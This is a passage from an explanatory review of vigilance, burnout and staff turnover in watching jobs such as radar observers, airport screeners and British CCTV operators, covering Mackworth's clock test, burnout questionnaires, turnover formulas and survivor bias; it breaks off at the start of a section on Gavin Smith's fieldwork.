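# Stress, burnout and staff turnover in jobs that consist of watching

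## Passive monitoring jobs, strain and burnout: the basic ideas

Some jobs consist mainly of watching. The first that psychologists studied closely was that of the radar observer in British patrol aircraft during the Second World War. For an hour at a stretch, and often much longer, the observer watched a radar scope for a small blip that could mean a German submarine in the Bay of Biscay below. Most of the time there was no blip. The observer had nothing to adjust and little to decide, but could not look away because a blip could come at any moment. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Research Council, recounts that observers missed more and more blips as the watch went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard.

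In a passive monitoring job, a person mostly watches for rare events and acts only when one occurs. Automation has spread this work well beyond radar. When a machine takes over the moment-to-moment running of a plant or a vehicle, the person who used to run it often stays on to supervise. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* links this shift to the growing number of monitoring tasks. Researchers have mostly studied how well people watch, and less often how watching affects them, including whether it causes strain (harm or discomfort such as fatigue, distress or poor sleep) or makes them quit.

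The jobs differ a good deal in how much happens and in what the watcher can do about it.

| Job | How often something happens | Does an alarm help? | Act or only report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCTV operator | Incidents now and then, with long gaps | Seldom | Mostly reports, by radio or phone |
| Airport X-ray screener | A new bag every few seconds, a real bomb or gun very rarely | Software marks some items | Can hold the bag for a search |
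| Process plant operator | Small corrections all shift, serious upsets rarely | Yes, sometimes too many at once | Acts, up to shutting the plant down |
| Air traffic controller in light traffic | Few aircraft, conflicts rarely | Often, for aircraft on converging paths | Acts, through instructions to pilots |
| Ship's officer alone on watch | Hours can pass without another ship | Sometimes, if the officer has set it | Acts, by changing course or speed |
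| Safety driver in a self-driving car | From several times a trip to almost never | Often no warning | Acts, within seconds |
| Remote assistant of self-driving cars | Whenever a car gets stuck | Yes, the car sends a request | Mostly advises the car |
| Supervisor of AI agents | Varies widely | Only where the agent asks for approval | Acts, if the employer has given access |
| Human reviewer required by law | A steady stream of outputs, few of them wrong | Seldom | Can overrule, at least on paper |

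The X-ray screener is a borderline case. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes vigilance, which it compares to driving down a long empty highway, from sustained attention, which it compares to driving in city traffic at rush hour. A screener with a queue of bags is busy, as in sustained attention, but is also watching for something that rarely appears, as in vigilance.

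### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn, for the Royal Air Force, why its observers were missing submarines and how long a shift should last. In place of a radar scope, he used a laboratory task called the clock test. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face one step every second, occasionally jumping two steps, and the watcher had to report each double jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. At the lower rate, about one step in 150 was a double jump.

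Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The break fully restored performance. A fall in detection or slowing of response during continuous watching is called the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also had one group wait for a telephone message during the two-hour watch. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Another group saw a second display on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone, and were warned to expect more signals there. The warning made no difference, so knowing that part of the watch was important did not help people get through it. Telling watchers how well they were doing did help, according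 to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research. Few monitoring jobs offer much feedback of this kind, because a watcher who misses something often never finds out.

The size of the effect varies. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies on a common basis and found that for simple, stationary signals the loss was small and almost all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals to eye fatigue. He also thought that none of the studies fully met his standards. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three curves from different laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent, and in the other two it fell from around 70 percent to a little above 50 percent.

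A watcher may start to report fewer signals because sensitivity drops, which makes signals harder to tell from everything else, or because the watcher has learned that signals are rare and becomes more cautious about reporting one. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these explains more of the decline, and some suspect a simpler cause, that people stop looking for a while. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent work that points mainly to caution and lapses of attention. A screener who lets more through late in a session may therefore still be able to see signals as well as at the start.

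How far these findings apply to real jobs is less certain than the amount of research suggests. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a 2024 study, counted 608 papers on the decrement in the Medline database, and only four had looked for it in real work. Two of the four were on radar. One found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes but gave few details of its methods, and the other found none among 16 operators watching live air traffic. The decrement is also a measure of detection and doesn't directly measure how the watcher feels. Someone could miss more signals without suffering, or be exhausted after catching every one.

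### Hard work or empty work?

Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at watching over time. The answer matters for understanding strain, because the competing explanations imply very different experiences of the job.

People who do monitoring tasks say that the tasks are effortful, tiring and stressful. Grier and colleagues (2003) describe the traditional view that such tasks are tedious but benign and leave the watcher under-aroused. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early theories of this kind could not explain the reported effort, fatigue and stress.

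The overload account starts from those complaints. It treats attention as a limited supply that continuous watching drains without giving it time to refill, and the watcher is doing what *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls "hard mental work". Performance tends to fall further when the task is more demanding, and further still when people have slept badly, which supports this account.

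Defenders of the underload account reply that the work is so empty that attention drifts. People have done worse on an easy monitoring task alone than when they had a second task alongside it, they report more wandering thoughts as time passes, and making the task more engaging has improved their performance. Hemmerich and colleagues describe attempts to combine the accounts. In one, both too little and too much load cause trouble and a moderate load is best, but the experiment that showed this most clearly has not always replicated. In another, the supply of attention stays constant but the control that keeps it on the task weakens.

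Researchers have not settled whether watching overloads or underloads people. The two theories lead to different advice, since an overloaded watcher needs shorter watches and an underloaded one needs more to do. Both theories support rest breaks, which is one reason Mackworth's finding about breaks could not decide between them.

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement comes from imposing the watch on people. Hemmerich and colleagues think this goes too far, because similar failures occur outside the laboratory. But they cite evidence that people watch better when they control the pace, which an employee on a fixed rota usually can't do.

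### What burnout is, and what it is not

The World Health Organization (2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, describes burnout as a syndrome "resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". It lists burnout in its classification of diseases, the ICD-11, among the reasons people contact health services, but does not count it as a medical condition. AIHA's *WHO Classifies Burn-Out as an "Occupational Phenomenon"* notes that the term applies only to work.

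Burnout has three dimensions. Exhaustion is the feeling of having nothing left to give. Cynicism is a negative, detached attitude to the job. *Organizational Justice, Professional Identification, Empathy, and Meaningful Work During COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of doctors and nurses, describes it as a way of protecting oneself from exhaustion. Ineffectiveness is the sense of being bad at the work or achieving nothing by it. Passive monitoring may be especially likely to make people feel ineffective. Nurses see patients recover, but a good night for plant operators is one in which nothing happens, and they can find it difficult to feel that they caused that.

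*Within- and between-person factor structure of the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory* explains that researchers first described burnout in people who serve clients and later widened the definition to cover other workers. Under the wider definition, watchers who have no clients can also burn out. *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* (2026) reports burnout in 4 to 7 percent of working people in general, though any such figure depends on the questionnaire and the cutoff score used.

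A watcher who is struggling at four in the morning may be sleepy, bored or passively fatigued rather than burned out. Sleepiness comes from lost sleep or the time of day, and sleep relieves it. Boredom comes from having too little of interest to attend to, and it can lift as soon as something happens. Passive fatigue is tiredness from long monitoring with little to do. A safety driver has it after three uneventful hours, even after a full night's rest, whereas a busy controller at the end of a rush has active fatigue, which comes from overload.

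These short-term states can lead to one another. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes how, in automated driving, a person whose vigilance is falling becomes prone to both distraction and drowsiness, and then starts doing other things. This is disengagement, the withdrawal of attention or effort from the task while still on duty. (One common burnout questionnaire uses the same word for cynicism.) Burnout develops over a longer period and persists after a few days off. Repeated passive fatigue could plausibly lead to burnout, but a survey that finds people tired at the end of a shift cannot show that it does.

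### Two models of job stress

In 1979 the American researcher Robert Karasek published the demand-control model, which sorts jobs by their psychological demands and by how much control workers have, meaning both a say over the work and a chance to use and develop skills. He expected the most strain in jobs with high demands and low control. He called jobs with high demands and high control "active" and thought people learned from them. Jobs with low demands and low control are "passive", and he expected people in them to lose skills and take less initiative, even outside work.

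A CCTV operator on the night shift in a town's control room watches a wall of screens, may not leave it, and telephones the police if something happens. The operator clearly has little control over the work, while the demands are harder to classify. Questionnaires in Karasek's tradition measure demands with items about working fast, working hard and having too much to do. The operator would probably answer no to most of these, which makes this a passive job. But if the overload account of vigilance is right, the operator is doing hard mental work that these items barely cover, and the job is high-strain. A low demands score therefore cannot by itself prove that watching is easy.

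Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues proposed the job demands-resources model in 2001. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort and so put strain on people. Resources are the parts that help people do the work, ease the demands or let them develop, such as feedback, support from colleagues, a say in decisions and decent pay. In the model, high demands lead mainly to exhaustion, and a lack of resources leads mainly to cynicism. They found this pattern among 374 employees in human services, industry and transport.

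For the same CCTV operator, the demands include staying alert, working at night and taking the blame for a missed assault. The resources are few, and the operator may never hear what the police found after a call. On this model, the night work and constant attention would cause exhaustion, while the lack of feedback would make the job feel pointless. A supervisor who passed on the outcome of every call might therefore reduce the operator's cynicism without much effect on the exhaustion.

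The models also treat pay differently. Karasek's model leaves it out, whereas the job demands-resources model can treat it as a resource. That is useful here because many watching jobs pay badly, and *Is Stress in Contact Centers Inevitable?* lists low pay, heavy workload and lack of control among the known risks for burnout. But almost anything about a job can count as a demand or a resource, so the model is hard to prove wrong. It can fit both a job where the watching harms staff and one where the wages and rota do, and only field evidence can show which is the case.

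### Automation complacency

Many watchers monitor a machine that nearly always works. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it usually works. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long the person has been watching, complacency depends on the machine's record and can be present from the first minute of a shift. The word "complacency" sounds like an accusation, which is not always fair. If a system has been right a thousand times in a row, checking it less is a fairly sensible use of limited attention, even though the employer may be counting on the watcher to catch the next failure.

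In a 1996 flight simulation by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, an automated system monitored the engines and failed only once. People who also had to steer and manage fuel were worse at noticing the failure than people who handled the engine monitoring themselves. Fewer of the people with these extra tasks caught it in the last ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the first ten. People who only watched the engine system caught it about equally often early and late. Giving bored watchers other work may therefore relieve their boredom but make them worse at checking.

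## How burnout and staff turnover are measured, and where field data mislead

Most field evidence on watching jobs consists of the share of staff who left in a year and the share who scored as burned out. Either figure can change a great deal with the formula or cutoff used, even when the staff feel no different.

### The turnover rate

The usual formula, which *The impact of role conflict on turnover intention among faculty members* gives, is:

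turnover rate = (people who left during the year ÷ average number of staff that year) × 100

A control room that averages 50 staff and loses 10 in a year has a turnover rate of 20 percent. The rate can pass 100 percent, because one post can lose several people in a year. Among screeners at large US airports in the late 1990s, it averaged 126 percent. For an employer with 100 posts, that rate could mean that nearly everyone leaves once and a typical screener lasts nine or ten months. It could also mean that 80 people stay all year while the employer refills the other 20 posts about six times each, and the people in those posts last about two months.

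In the first workplace, something about the whole job drives people out, or the pay is so low that they treat it as a stopgap. In the second, most staff can evidently live with the job, and the problem is in 20 posts. Those might be the permanent night posts, or the ones given to new recruits, who discover within weeks that they can't stand the work. Counting how many people worked through the whole year would distinguish the two cases.

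Turnover formulas also differ. *The Association Between Job Stress and Intention to Leave in Healthcare Institutions* adds arrivals to departures before dividing by the workforce. *Comparison of Intent-to-Leave With Actual Turnover Within the FAA* (Dollar and Broach, 2006) divides departures from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs US air traffic controllers, by the number of people who worked there at any time during the year. If the employer with 100 posts replaces all 126 leavers, its rate is 126 percent by the usual formula, 252 percent with arrivals added, and 56 percent by the FAA method. The FAA rate can never exceed 100 percent.

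Turnover rates also depend on who counts as a leaver. A resignation may be a sign of strain, but a dismissal usually reflects the employer's standards more, and a transfer can happen for almost any reason. Dollar and Broach counted everyone who left the agency for any reason, and its rate rose from 3.8 percent in 2002 to 5.8 percent in 2003, largely because the government had moved the agency's security functions to the new homeland security organisation, not because more people were dissatisfied. Transfers can also hide strain, since a CCTV operator who moves to a desk job with the same council has given up watching but does not appear among the council's departures.

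Annual turnover rates also differ from loss rates among new recruits. Suppose a control centre with 500 staff takes on 50 trainees and 20 of them leave before they qualify. The centre has lost 40 percent of its recruits, but if nobody else leaves, its annual turnover rate is only 4 percent. Judging whether newcomers can bear the work requires the recruit figure, and planning next year's hiring requires both.

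### What "percent burned out" means

Researchers mostly measure burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that Christina Maslach and colleagues developed in the 1980s. The original version has 22 statements about feelings at work, and respondents mark how often they have each feeling, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). The answers add up to three separate scores: emotional exhaustion (0 to 54), depersonalization, which is a callous or detached attitude to clients (0 to 30), and personal accomplishment (0 to 48). High scores point to burnout on the first two scales, and low scores do on the third.

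The 16-item General Survey, which can be used for people who watch screens and have no clients, scores exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy. Researchers usually average the answers instead of adding them, so each score runs from 0 to 6.

Researchers must choose cutoffs before they can report what percentage of workers are burned out. A common cutoff for exhaustion is a score of 27 or more, which amounts to having the feelings a few times a month. For depersonalization it is often 10 or more, which can mean once a month or less. Researchers must also decide whether a person has to meet one cutoff, two or all three to count as burned out.

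A 2018 systematic review of burnout among practising physicians shows how much these choices matter. It covered 182 studies, with 109,628 participants in 45 countries, and found at least 142 definitions of burnout or its components. Studies that used some version of Maslach's questionnaire had at least 47 definitions of overall burnout among them. Estimates of overall burnout ranged from 0 to 80.5 percent. The reviewers had planned to pool the results, but decided that the studies differed too much for a single figure to be meaningful.

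Burnout rates depend on how burnout is defined, and the clearest example comes from Danish general practitioners. Based on the same answers from the same doctors, 2.6 percent had burnout when the definition required a bad score on all three scales, and 24.1 percent had it when a high score on either exhaustion or depersonalization was enough.

Some researchers count people as exhausted if they score in the top quarter or top third of the study's own sample, so about that share will count as exhausted however harmful the job is. This cutoff can help identify the worst-off people within a control room, but it can't show whether the control room is worse than an office.

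Comparing a burnout rate of 30 percent among plant operators with one of 5 percent among workers in general is of little use unless both figures come from the same questionnaire and cutoff. Average scores are safer to compare.

### The people who have already gone

A questionnaire handed out at work reaches only the people who still work there. If strained people are more likely to leave, the survey will underestimate the strain the job causes, an error called survivor bias.

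Suppose an employer takes on 100 recruits and the work leaves 40 of them strained. Within a year, half of the strained recruits and a tenth of the others leave.

| | Strained | Not strained | Share strained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recruits | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Leave within the year | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| Still there to answer | 20 | 54 | 27% |

A survey at the end of the year finds 27 percent strained, not 40. An employer that ran the same survey at the start and end of the year might conclude that people get used to the job, although nobody in the example feels better. Refilling the 26 empty posts with similar recruits would raise the figure only to about 30 percent.

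The size of the error depends on how much strain raises the chance of leaving. *Health problems, turnover intention, and actual turnover among shift work female nurses* followed nurses over time and found that the odds of leaving were about three times as high for fatigued nurses as for others, and about three and a half times as high for nurses with disturbed sleep. Both estimates are rough, and the plausible range for fatigue ran from 1.2 to 7.5 times.

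The example exaggerates the error, because its strained recruits have nine times the others' odds of leaving. If their odds were only three times as high, a quarter of the strained recruits would leave in the first year instead of half, and the survey would show 36 percent strained, which is a small error. But the error would grow if the same rates held for five years and nobody's condition changed, because only 21 percent of the recruits still there would then be strained. Surveys of long-serving staff are therefore more suspect than surveys of newcomers.

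However, ScienceForWork, a foundation that summarises research for managers, describes a large meta-analysis in which stress had only a modest link with quitting. In workplaces where high stress was normal, more stressed people were less likely to leave, so a survey there could overstate the strain. The same summary lists monotony, little autonomy and a lack of feedback among the reasons people quit, and many watching jobs have all three. Surveys of watchers may therefore understate boredom more than stress.

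The best way to check is to find the people who left. Madeleine Bourdouxhe and colleagues (1999) did something close to this at a Canadian oil refinery that had run rotating 12-hour shifts for 20 years. They interviewed operators who no longer worked rotating shifts, according to IRSST's *Effects of 12-hour shifts on the health and safety of petroleum refinery*. They also observed the work around the clock, gave questionnaires to operators and their spouses, and examined medical and absence records.

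The most marked effects of the schedule were among these former shift workers, so a survey of current shift workers alone would have missed those effects. Current shift workers also had serious problems, including lost sleep, chronic fatigue, poor health and disrupted family life.

Bourdouxhe and colleagues say selection played a "protective" role, because people who tolerated the shifts badly moved off them. They expected this effect to weaken because the refinery was hiring few replacements, had few day jobs for ageing operators, and had delayed retirement by five years. More people who coped badly would then stay on shift, so the shift workers as a group could start to look worse even if the schedule didn't change.

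The study can't show how much of the former workers' ill health the shifts caused, since some may have been ill before they left the rotation. It also concluded that there were too few operators, that they were overworked, and that understaffing forced them to work overtime on their rest days, so its results don't isolate the effects of watching. Surveys of former workers can also miss fatigue that fades after they leave. OSHwiki describes research in which chronic fatigue eased after people gave up shift work, while other effects on quality of life did not clearly improve. Someone interviewed two years after leaving may therefore report too little fatigue.

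### Intending to quit and quitting

Finding former staff is expensive, so many researchers ask current staff whether they intend to leave. Hom, Lee and colleagues, in *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research*, note that researchers use intention to quit as a proxy when they lack data on actual quitting. Intention predicts quitting better than job satisfaction does, but not very well.

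An early meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.50 between intending to leave a job and leaving it. *Rocking at 81 and Rolling at 34* cites another meta-analysis, of 29 American studies, in which the correlation was only 0.32 in magnitude and depended on unemployment, presumably because people who want to leave stay when other jobs are scarce.

Even when intention to leave and actual departure correlate at 0.50, most of those who intend to leave can still stay. Suppose that 30 of 100 operators say they intend to leave and 15 leave within a year. If 13 of those 15 had said they would go, the correlation is about 0.5, but 17 of the 30 who intended to leave are still there. At a correlation of about 0.3, 10 of the 30 leave, along with 5 of the 70 who had not planned to.

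Wong and Cheng (2020), in *The Turnover Intention–Behaviour Link*, explain the gap between intending to quit and quitting partly by the fact that ticking a box on a survey has no consequences, whereas resigning can have serious ones, which people may weigh properly only when they have to decide. They combined 152 samples, covering 216,093 employees in 18 countries, and found that the link between intention and behaviour varied with national culture and was stronger, for instance, in more individualistic countries. HKUST (2021), the Hong Kong university where Wong works, adds that events such as a pregnancy or a spouse's move can make people leave jobs they were happy in.

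Dollar and Broach compared intended with actual turnover at the FAA. In 1997, 12.6 percent of the staff who answered a survey intended to leave within a year, and 4.0 percent of staff left in the following year. The corresponding figures were 5.0 and 2.9 percent for 2000, and 5.2 and 4.5 percent for 2003. The 1997 survey offered "take the next early retirement buyout" as an answer, but even without those answers, the share who intended to leave was twice the share who left. The two rates were close in 2003, but because the survey was anonymous, we can't tell whether the people who left were the ones who had said they would.

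Comparisons between employers are even less reliable. Cohen, Blake and Goodman (2016), in *Does Turnover Intention Matter?*, studied 180 US federal agencies and found that different factors predicted the share of staff who wanted to leave and the share who left. They concluded that managers would learn more from an agency's demographics and management practices than from asking staff about their plans. But Nguyen, Bettini and colleagues, in *Comparing Turnover Intentions and Actual Turnover in the Public Sector Workforce*, studied data on 102,970 American schoolteachers and found that intention was distinct from quitting but strongly related to it. In the study of shift-work nurses, those who intended to leave had nearly six times the odds of leaving.

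Intention to leave is therefore a fair guide to which people are likelier to leave, but a poor guide to how many will. *Biopsychosocial and Occupational Health of Emergency Healthcare Professionals* combined three large studies and found that 62 percent of emergency staff intended to leave, with individual studies reporting from 50 to 90 percent. These figures don't mean that most of them will be gone next year.

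A wish to quit may matter even when the person stays. Dollar and Broach suggest that it could be a sign of psychological withdrawal from the work. That would be worrying in a watching job, because someone who wants to leave but can't still has to watch the screen.

### Causes and effects in the same questionnaire

Many studies ask people about their working conditions and their strain in a single questionnaire. After a bad night's sleep, an operator may rate the work as duller, the supervisor as less helpful and their own exhaustion as worse than they would after a good night. The three ratings are then correlated, and dull work appears to cause exhaustion. Researchers call this common-method bias. *Impact of Job Demands and Resources on Nurses’ Burnout* acknowledges that it may have affected its results.

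Even where burnout and the intention to leave are linked, a single survey can't show which causes the other. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.48 between the two but could not determine the direction. Burnout may make people want to leave, or people who have decided to leave but are stuck may become cynical about the job as a result. The same caution applies to surveys of people who oversee AI tools.

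The remedy is to collect data at different times and from different sources. Hom and colleagues describe the design that became standard in turnover research, in which researchers measure attitudes first and later record who quit voluntarily. In a CCTV room, researchers could take the number of incidents per shift from the log, ask operators about strain in January, and check resignations in December.

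Personnel records can also mislead about why people leave. *I'm too old for this!* followed employees for two years and counted them as having left if their company no longer listed them for the survey. It could not distinguish resignations from layoffs or disability retirements.

### Who lets the researcher in

Researchers usually need the employer's permission to study people who work in control rooms, at checkpoints or on ships' bridges. The employer can then choose the site and the shift, decide who is free to take part, and perhaps ask to see the results first. It is hard to know which way this biases the evidence, because a company with contented staff risks little by allowing a survey, but one that is losing people has more reason to commission one.

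Staff may also answer cautiously if they think a manager will see the form. Anonymity helps, but as Cohen and colleagues point out, researchers then usually can't connect an answer with the person who later resigns. Some people don't answer at all, and in the review of physician burnout, only 12 of the 182 studies established that respondents were comparable with non-respondents. Survey results could leave out watchers who are still working but are too exhausted to fill in a form.

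### Accident reports

Accident investigators can often demand an employer's rotas and logs and reconstruct how long someone had been awake. But they study only shifts that had accidents, which is a serious limitation when accident counts are the main evidence, as they often are for ships.

Suppose that in 30 of 100 ship accidents the officer was alone on watch. If officers stand 30 percent of all watches alone, the accident rate is the same whether or not they are alone. If they stand only 10 percent alone, the rate on those watches is nearly four times the rate on the others. If they stand 60 percent alone, the rate is lower on the watches they stand alone. The accident reports would be identical in all three cases because they don't show how many uneventful watches officers stood alone.

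The reports also can't show how common strain is, because they leave out exhausted officers who get through every night without hitting anything and those who resign at the next port.

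## CCTV operators: screens, shifts and boredom

Unlike accident investigators, who study shifts that went wrong, researchers in CCTV control rooms have sat beside operators through ordinary shifts and recorded what happened, including the uneventful hours. They did most of this work in Britain between 1990 and 2010, so it describes older equipment, but it remains some of the closest observation of any watching job.

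### What operators do on a shift

An operator in a town-centre control room sits in front of a bank of monitors, usually with a separate screen nearby for a closer look. The operator spends much of the shift scanning, calling up one camera after another and steering those that can pan, tilt and zoom towards anyone who seems worth watching. Requests also come in by radio. When a shop reports a thief who has just left, the operator follows the person from camera to camera, directs a guard or police officer, tries to get a picture clear enough for a court, and then writes up the log.

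Reviewing recorded footage is a separate task. When police officers ask for evidence of something nobody saw live, someone has to find the right few minutes. Gill and Spriggs (2005), in *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, a study for the Home Office, found that a search took an average of 18 minutes on one digital system and 40 minutes on a tape system. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) list the length of the task and interruptions among the factors that make such reviews less effective.

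Some control rooms have duties besides watching cameras. *Behind the Camera* (Baillie, 2019) describes a council control room in northern England that opened in 1996 with 69 cameras in two towns and had 128 cameras in five towns by 2019. Its staff also handle alarms from elderly and disabled people at home, so they can be busy even on nights when little happens on the cameras.

In *Surveying the Scene*, Luff and Heath (1999) found that operators on the London Underground surveyed stations actively. Operators choose what to look at next, even when hours go by with nothing to report, so "passive monitoring" is a slightly misleading name for the work.

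### How often something happens

In the 1990s Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong spent 600 hours in three British control rooms that watched commercial centres around the clock. According to Statewatch's *UK*, a review of their book, the police were sent out 45 times and made 12 arrests during those hours. That is about one deployment every 13 hours and one arrest every 50 hours.

Gill and Spriggs covered more control rooms, with 462 hours of observation across 13 of them. Over 48 hours, operators usually spotted 20 or fewer incidents in the area under study. The highest count was 57, in a city centre, and the count was below six in each of three residential areas. Operators in most of the rooms also watched other places, so these figures understate how much they had to look at. But only a third of the incidents involved an identifiable offence.

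The type of camera seemed to greatly affect how many incidents operators spotted. In three rooms with fixed cameras, operators spotted 17 incidents live in 108 hours, or about one every six hours. In rooms with steerable cameras, they averaged more than 100 in 48 hours, or about two an hour. Gill and Spriggs put this down partly to boredom, because operators can only watch the picture from a fixed camera. Camera type may not explain the whole difference, since 13 to 17 fixed cameras also had to share each monitor. Still, the result fits the evidence that people watch better when they have some control over the task.

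Operators heard little from outside the control room. The police called the control rooms 92 times in the 462 hours, or once every five hours, and nearly half of those calls came while a police officer was sitting in the room. Operators reported only a quarter of the crime-related incidents to the police. One incident they did not report involved a man with a knife in a bar. Some had stopped using the direct line because police staff told them off for using it, and others resented being questioned about what they had seen. In terms of the job demands-resources model, these operators had little feedback or support, as well as few events to watch.

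Operators with few events to respond to have a lot of freedom in choosing whom to follow, which can harm the people they watch. When operators in Norris and Armstrong's study picked someone out to track, they had no apparent reason more than a third of the time. Black people were twice as likely as white people to be followed for no apparent reason.

### More cameras than one person can watch

Keval and Sasse, in *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), observed and interviewed 38 operators and 13 managers at 13 control rooms and found too many cameras and too few operators. They added that earlier researchers had already pointed out such failings and that control rooms had not improved in a decade. One control room in the Home Office study showed 148 cameras on ten monitors. In *Human Factors of CCTV* (2012), a review of about 40 publications, Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar mention a site where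 three operators shared 1,100 camera views, and only two did at night.

Suppose one operator has 200 cameras and looks at each in turn for three seconds. A full round takes ten minutes, so the operator has about a one in ten chance of seeing a one-minute incident on one of the cameras.

| Cameras per operator | Time for one round | Chance of a look at a one-minute incident | Chance of a look at a five-minute incident |
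|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 seconds | Certain | Certain |
| 100 | 5 minutes | 20% | Certain |
| 200 | 10 minutes | 10% | 50% |
| 367 (1,100 among three) | 18 minutes | 5% | 27% |
| 550 (1,100 between two) | 27 minutes | 4% | 18% |

These are the chances that an operator looks at an incident, but in three seconds the operator may not notice it. If operators recognise half of the incidents they look at, the chance of catching one falls from one in ten to one in twenty. Keeping up this pace for an eight-hour shift would also take 9,600 looks, nearly all at screens where nothing is happening.

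Operators don't watch all the screens equally. They linger on the street with the nightclubs at closing time, ignore the empty car park, and use radio calls to decide where to look. Calls from outside alerted them to 26 percent of the incidents that Gill and Spriggs recorded. Operators found the other 74 percent themselves, and that share ranged from 45 to 93 percent across the control rooms. These percentages cover only incidents that somebody noticed, as the observers had no count of those that everybody missed.

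Selective watching also meant that quieter areas could be neglected. In several rooms that covered both a busy centre and quieter estates, the centre got most of the attention. One residential system had 13 percent of its room's cameras but accounted for 7 percent of the incidents. Less crime may explain some of that gap, but operators also admitted that they had trouble finding time for the quieter places.

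### The limit of 16 images

Guidance on control rooms often says that one person can watch at most about 16 images at once. Schreibers and colleagues found this figure in most of the literature, but there is little evidence for it. Some of that evidence comes from field experiments on road traffic and railways by John Wood and a colleague, who recommended no more than 16 images when there is little movement and nine when there is a lot. In another of Wood's trials, ten traffic operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder of a motorway. They found the objects more reliably, but somewhat more slowly, when they saw one image at a time instead of four together.

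These tasks are fairly different from watching a town centre for fights. Many of the experimental reports also left out the size of the pictures or the operator's distance from them, and all the reports dealt with analogue equipment. A picture counts as one image whether it fills a large modern screen or a corner of an old monitor.

Pikaar and Lenior (2014), in *Human Factors Guidelines for CCTV control center design*, compared the limit of 12 to 16 images with practice. Their team visited eight sites and found that operators could have considerably more images than that, usually without reporting a problem. Only two of the sites were surveillance centres; the others included a ship's bridge and a canal lock. User satisfaction is also weak evidence here, because operators may never learn of the incidents they miss. The result does suggest that operators do not complain much about the number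 of images in itself.

It is probably better to count "scenes" than images, as Pikaar and Lenior propose. A scene is a set of pictures that belong together and serve one purpose, such as those from all the cameras along one direction of a road tunnel. They think an operator could monitor four tunnel tubes until something goes wrong in one of them, when a colleague usually has to take over the other three. *Human factors requirements in the design of CCTV systems* (2018), a later draft, includes a method for calculating workload and the number of scenes. But *HF Guidelines for the design of CCTV systems* says the evidence for some of its advice is weak, so 16 is best treated as a rule of thumb.

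A higher threshold may matter more for how operators experience the job. According to Schreibers and colleagues, operators with more than about 100 cameras stop searching and wait for someone to call, and their chance of detecting an incident falls substantially.

### How long operators can keep watching

People tend to detect less the longer they watch continuously, and there is some sign that this happens with CCTV images as well as with dots and pointers. Schreibers and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched videos of everyday actions and had to pick out rare threatening ones, such as a hand grasping a knife instead of something harmless like a hairdryer. Their detection rate fell over time, while the work felt harder. This supports the view that watching is tiring work and not just an absence of work. However, control room operators can take a call from a pub or turn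 a camera to look at the sea, which people in an experiment can't do, so the decline in a control room could be smaller.

Advice on breaks varies a lot. Wood and a colleague found that operators stay more attentive when they work in 20-minute blocks with five-minute rests between them. They also found that even five minutes of inspection may be too long when checking level crossings. One guideline recommends a break of five to ten minutes after 50 to 60 minutes, but Schreibers and colleagues think it was borrowed from general rules for office screen work. Some sources allow up to three hours of continuous surveillance and six hours in a day. Under the six-hour limit, an operator on a 12-hour shift should spend at least half of it doing something else.

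### Twelve hours or eight

The main British guidance comes from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government body that advised on security. Professional Security (2014) announced CPNI's free guide, *Human Factors in CCTV Control Rooms*, early that year. According to a CPNI passage reproduced in Intersec (2020), 12-hour shifts "may represent a greater risk to health and performance" than eight-hour ones. The risks listed are higher perceived workload, fatigue and stress, more errors and accidents, and worse health.

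The passage hedges its claim with "may". It describes 12-hour shifts as common in many settings and then discusses how shift work affects the body clock, which suggests that it relies on general shift research rather than a comparison of CCTV rooms. The article that quotes it comes from a company in the industry, which cites the passage to support its own decision. The advice could still be right, and the Canadian refinery workers on 12-hour rotations did report similar problems, though they weren't watching cameras.

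Staff also have a reason to want the longer shift, which gives them more days off. Suppose four people take turns to cover one desk day and night, each working an average of 42 hours a week. Each person comes to work about 273 times a year on eight-hour shifts and about 182 times on 12-hour shifts, which is 91 fewer journeys. Each works 91 night shifts a year on either rota, but on the 12-hour rota every night is four hours longer. An operator could reasonably prefer the extra days off and still be in a worse state at five in the morning.

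Total hours may matter as much as the length of a shift. Operators in Norris and Armstrong's three control rooms worked between 42 and 60 hours a week. Eight-hour shifts seven days a week come to 56 hours, so those at the top of the range were almost certainly working longer shifts, giving up their rest days, or both. They earned between £2.60 and £4.60 an hour, with overtime at the ordinary rate, no holiday pay and no recognised union. If these operators were exhausted, their hours and working conditions could have contributed as well as the screens.

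### Passing the empty hours

The sociologist Gavin Smith gives the fullest account of how the work feels. Between 2005 and 2007 he spent about 320 hours in British control rooms covering public streets, shops, transport facilities and a football stadium. In *Life through a Lens*, Smith (2016) describes sitting with operators as they worked, talking to them and taking notes, some of which he had to reconstruct from memory. One CCTV manager introduced him to most of the other sites, and he warns against treating the sites as typical.

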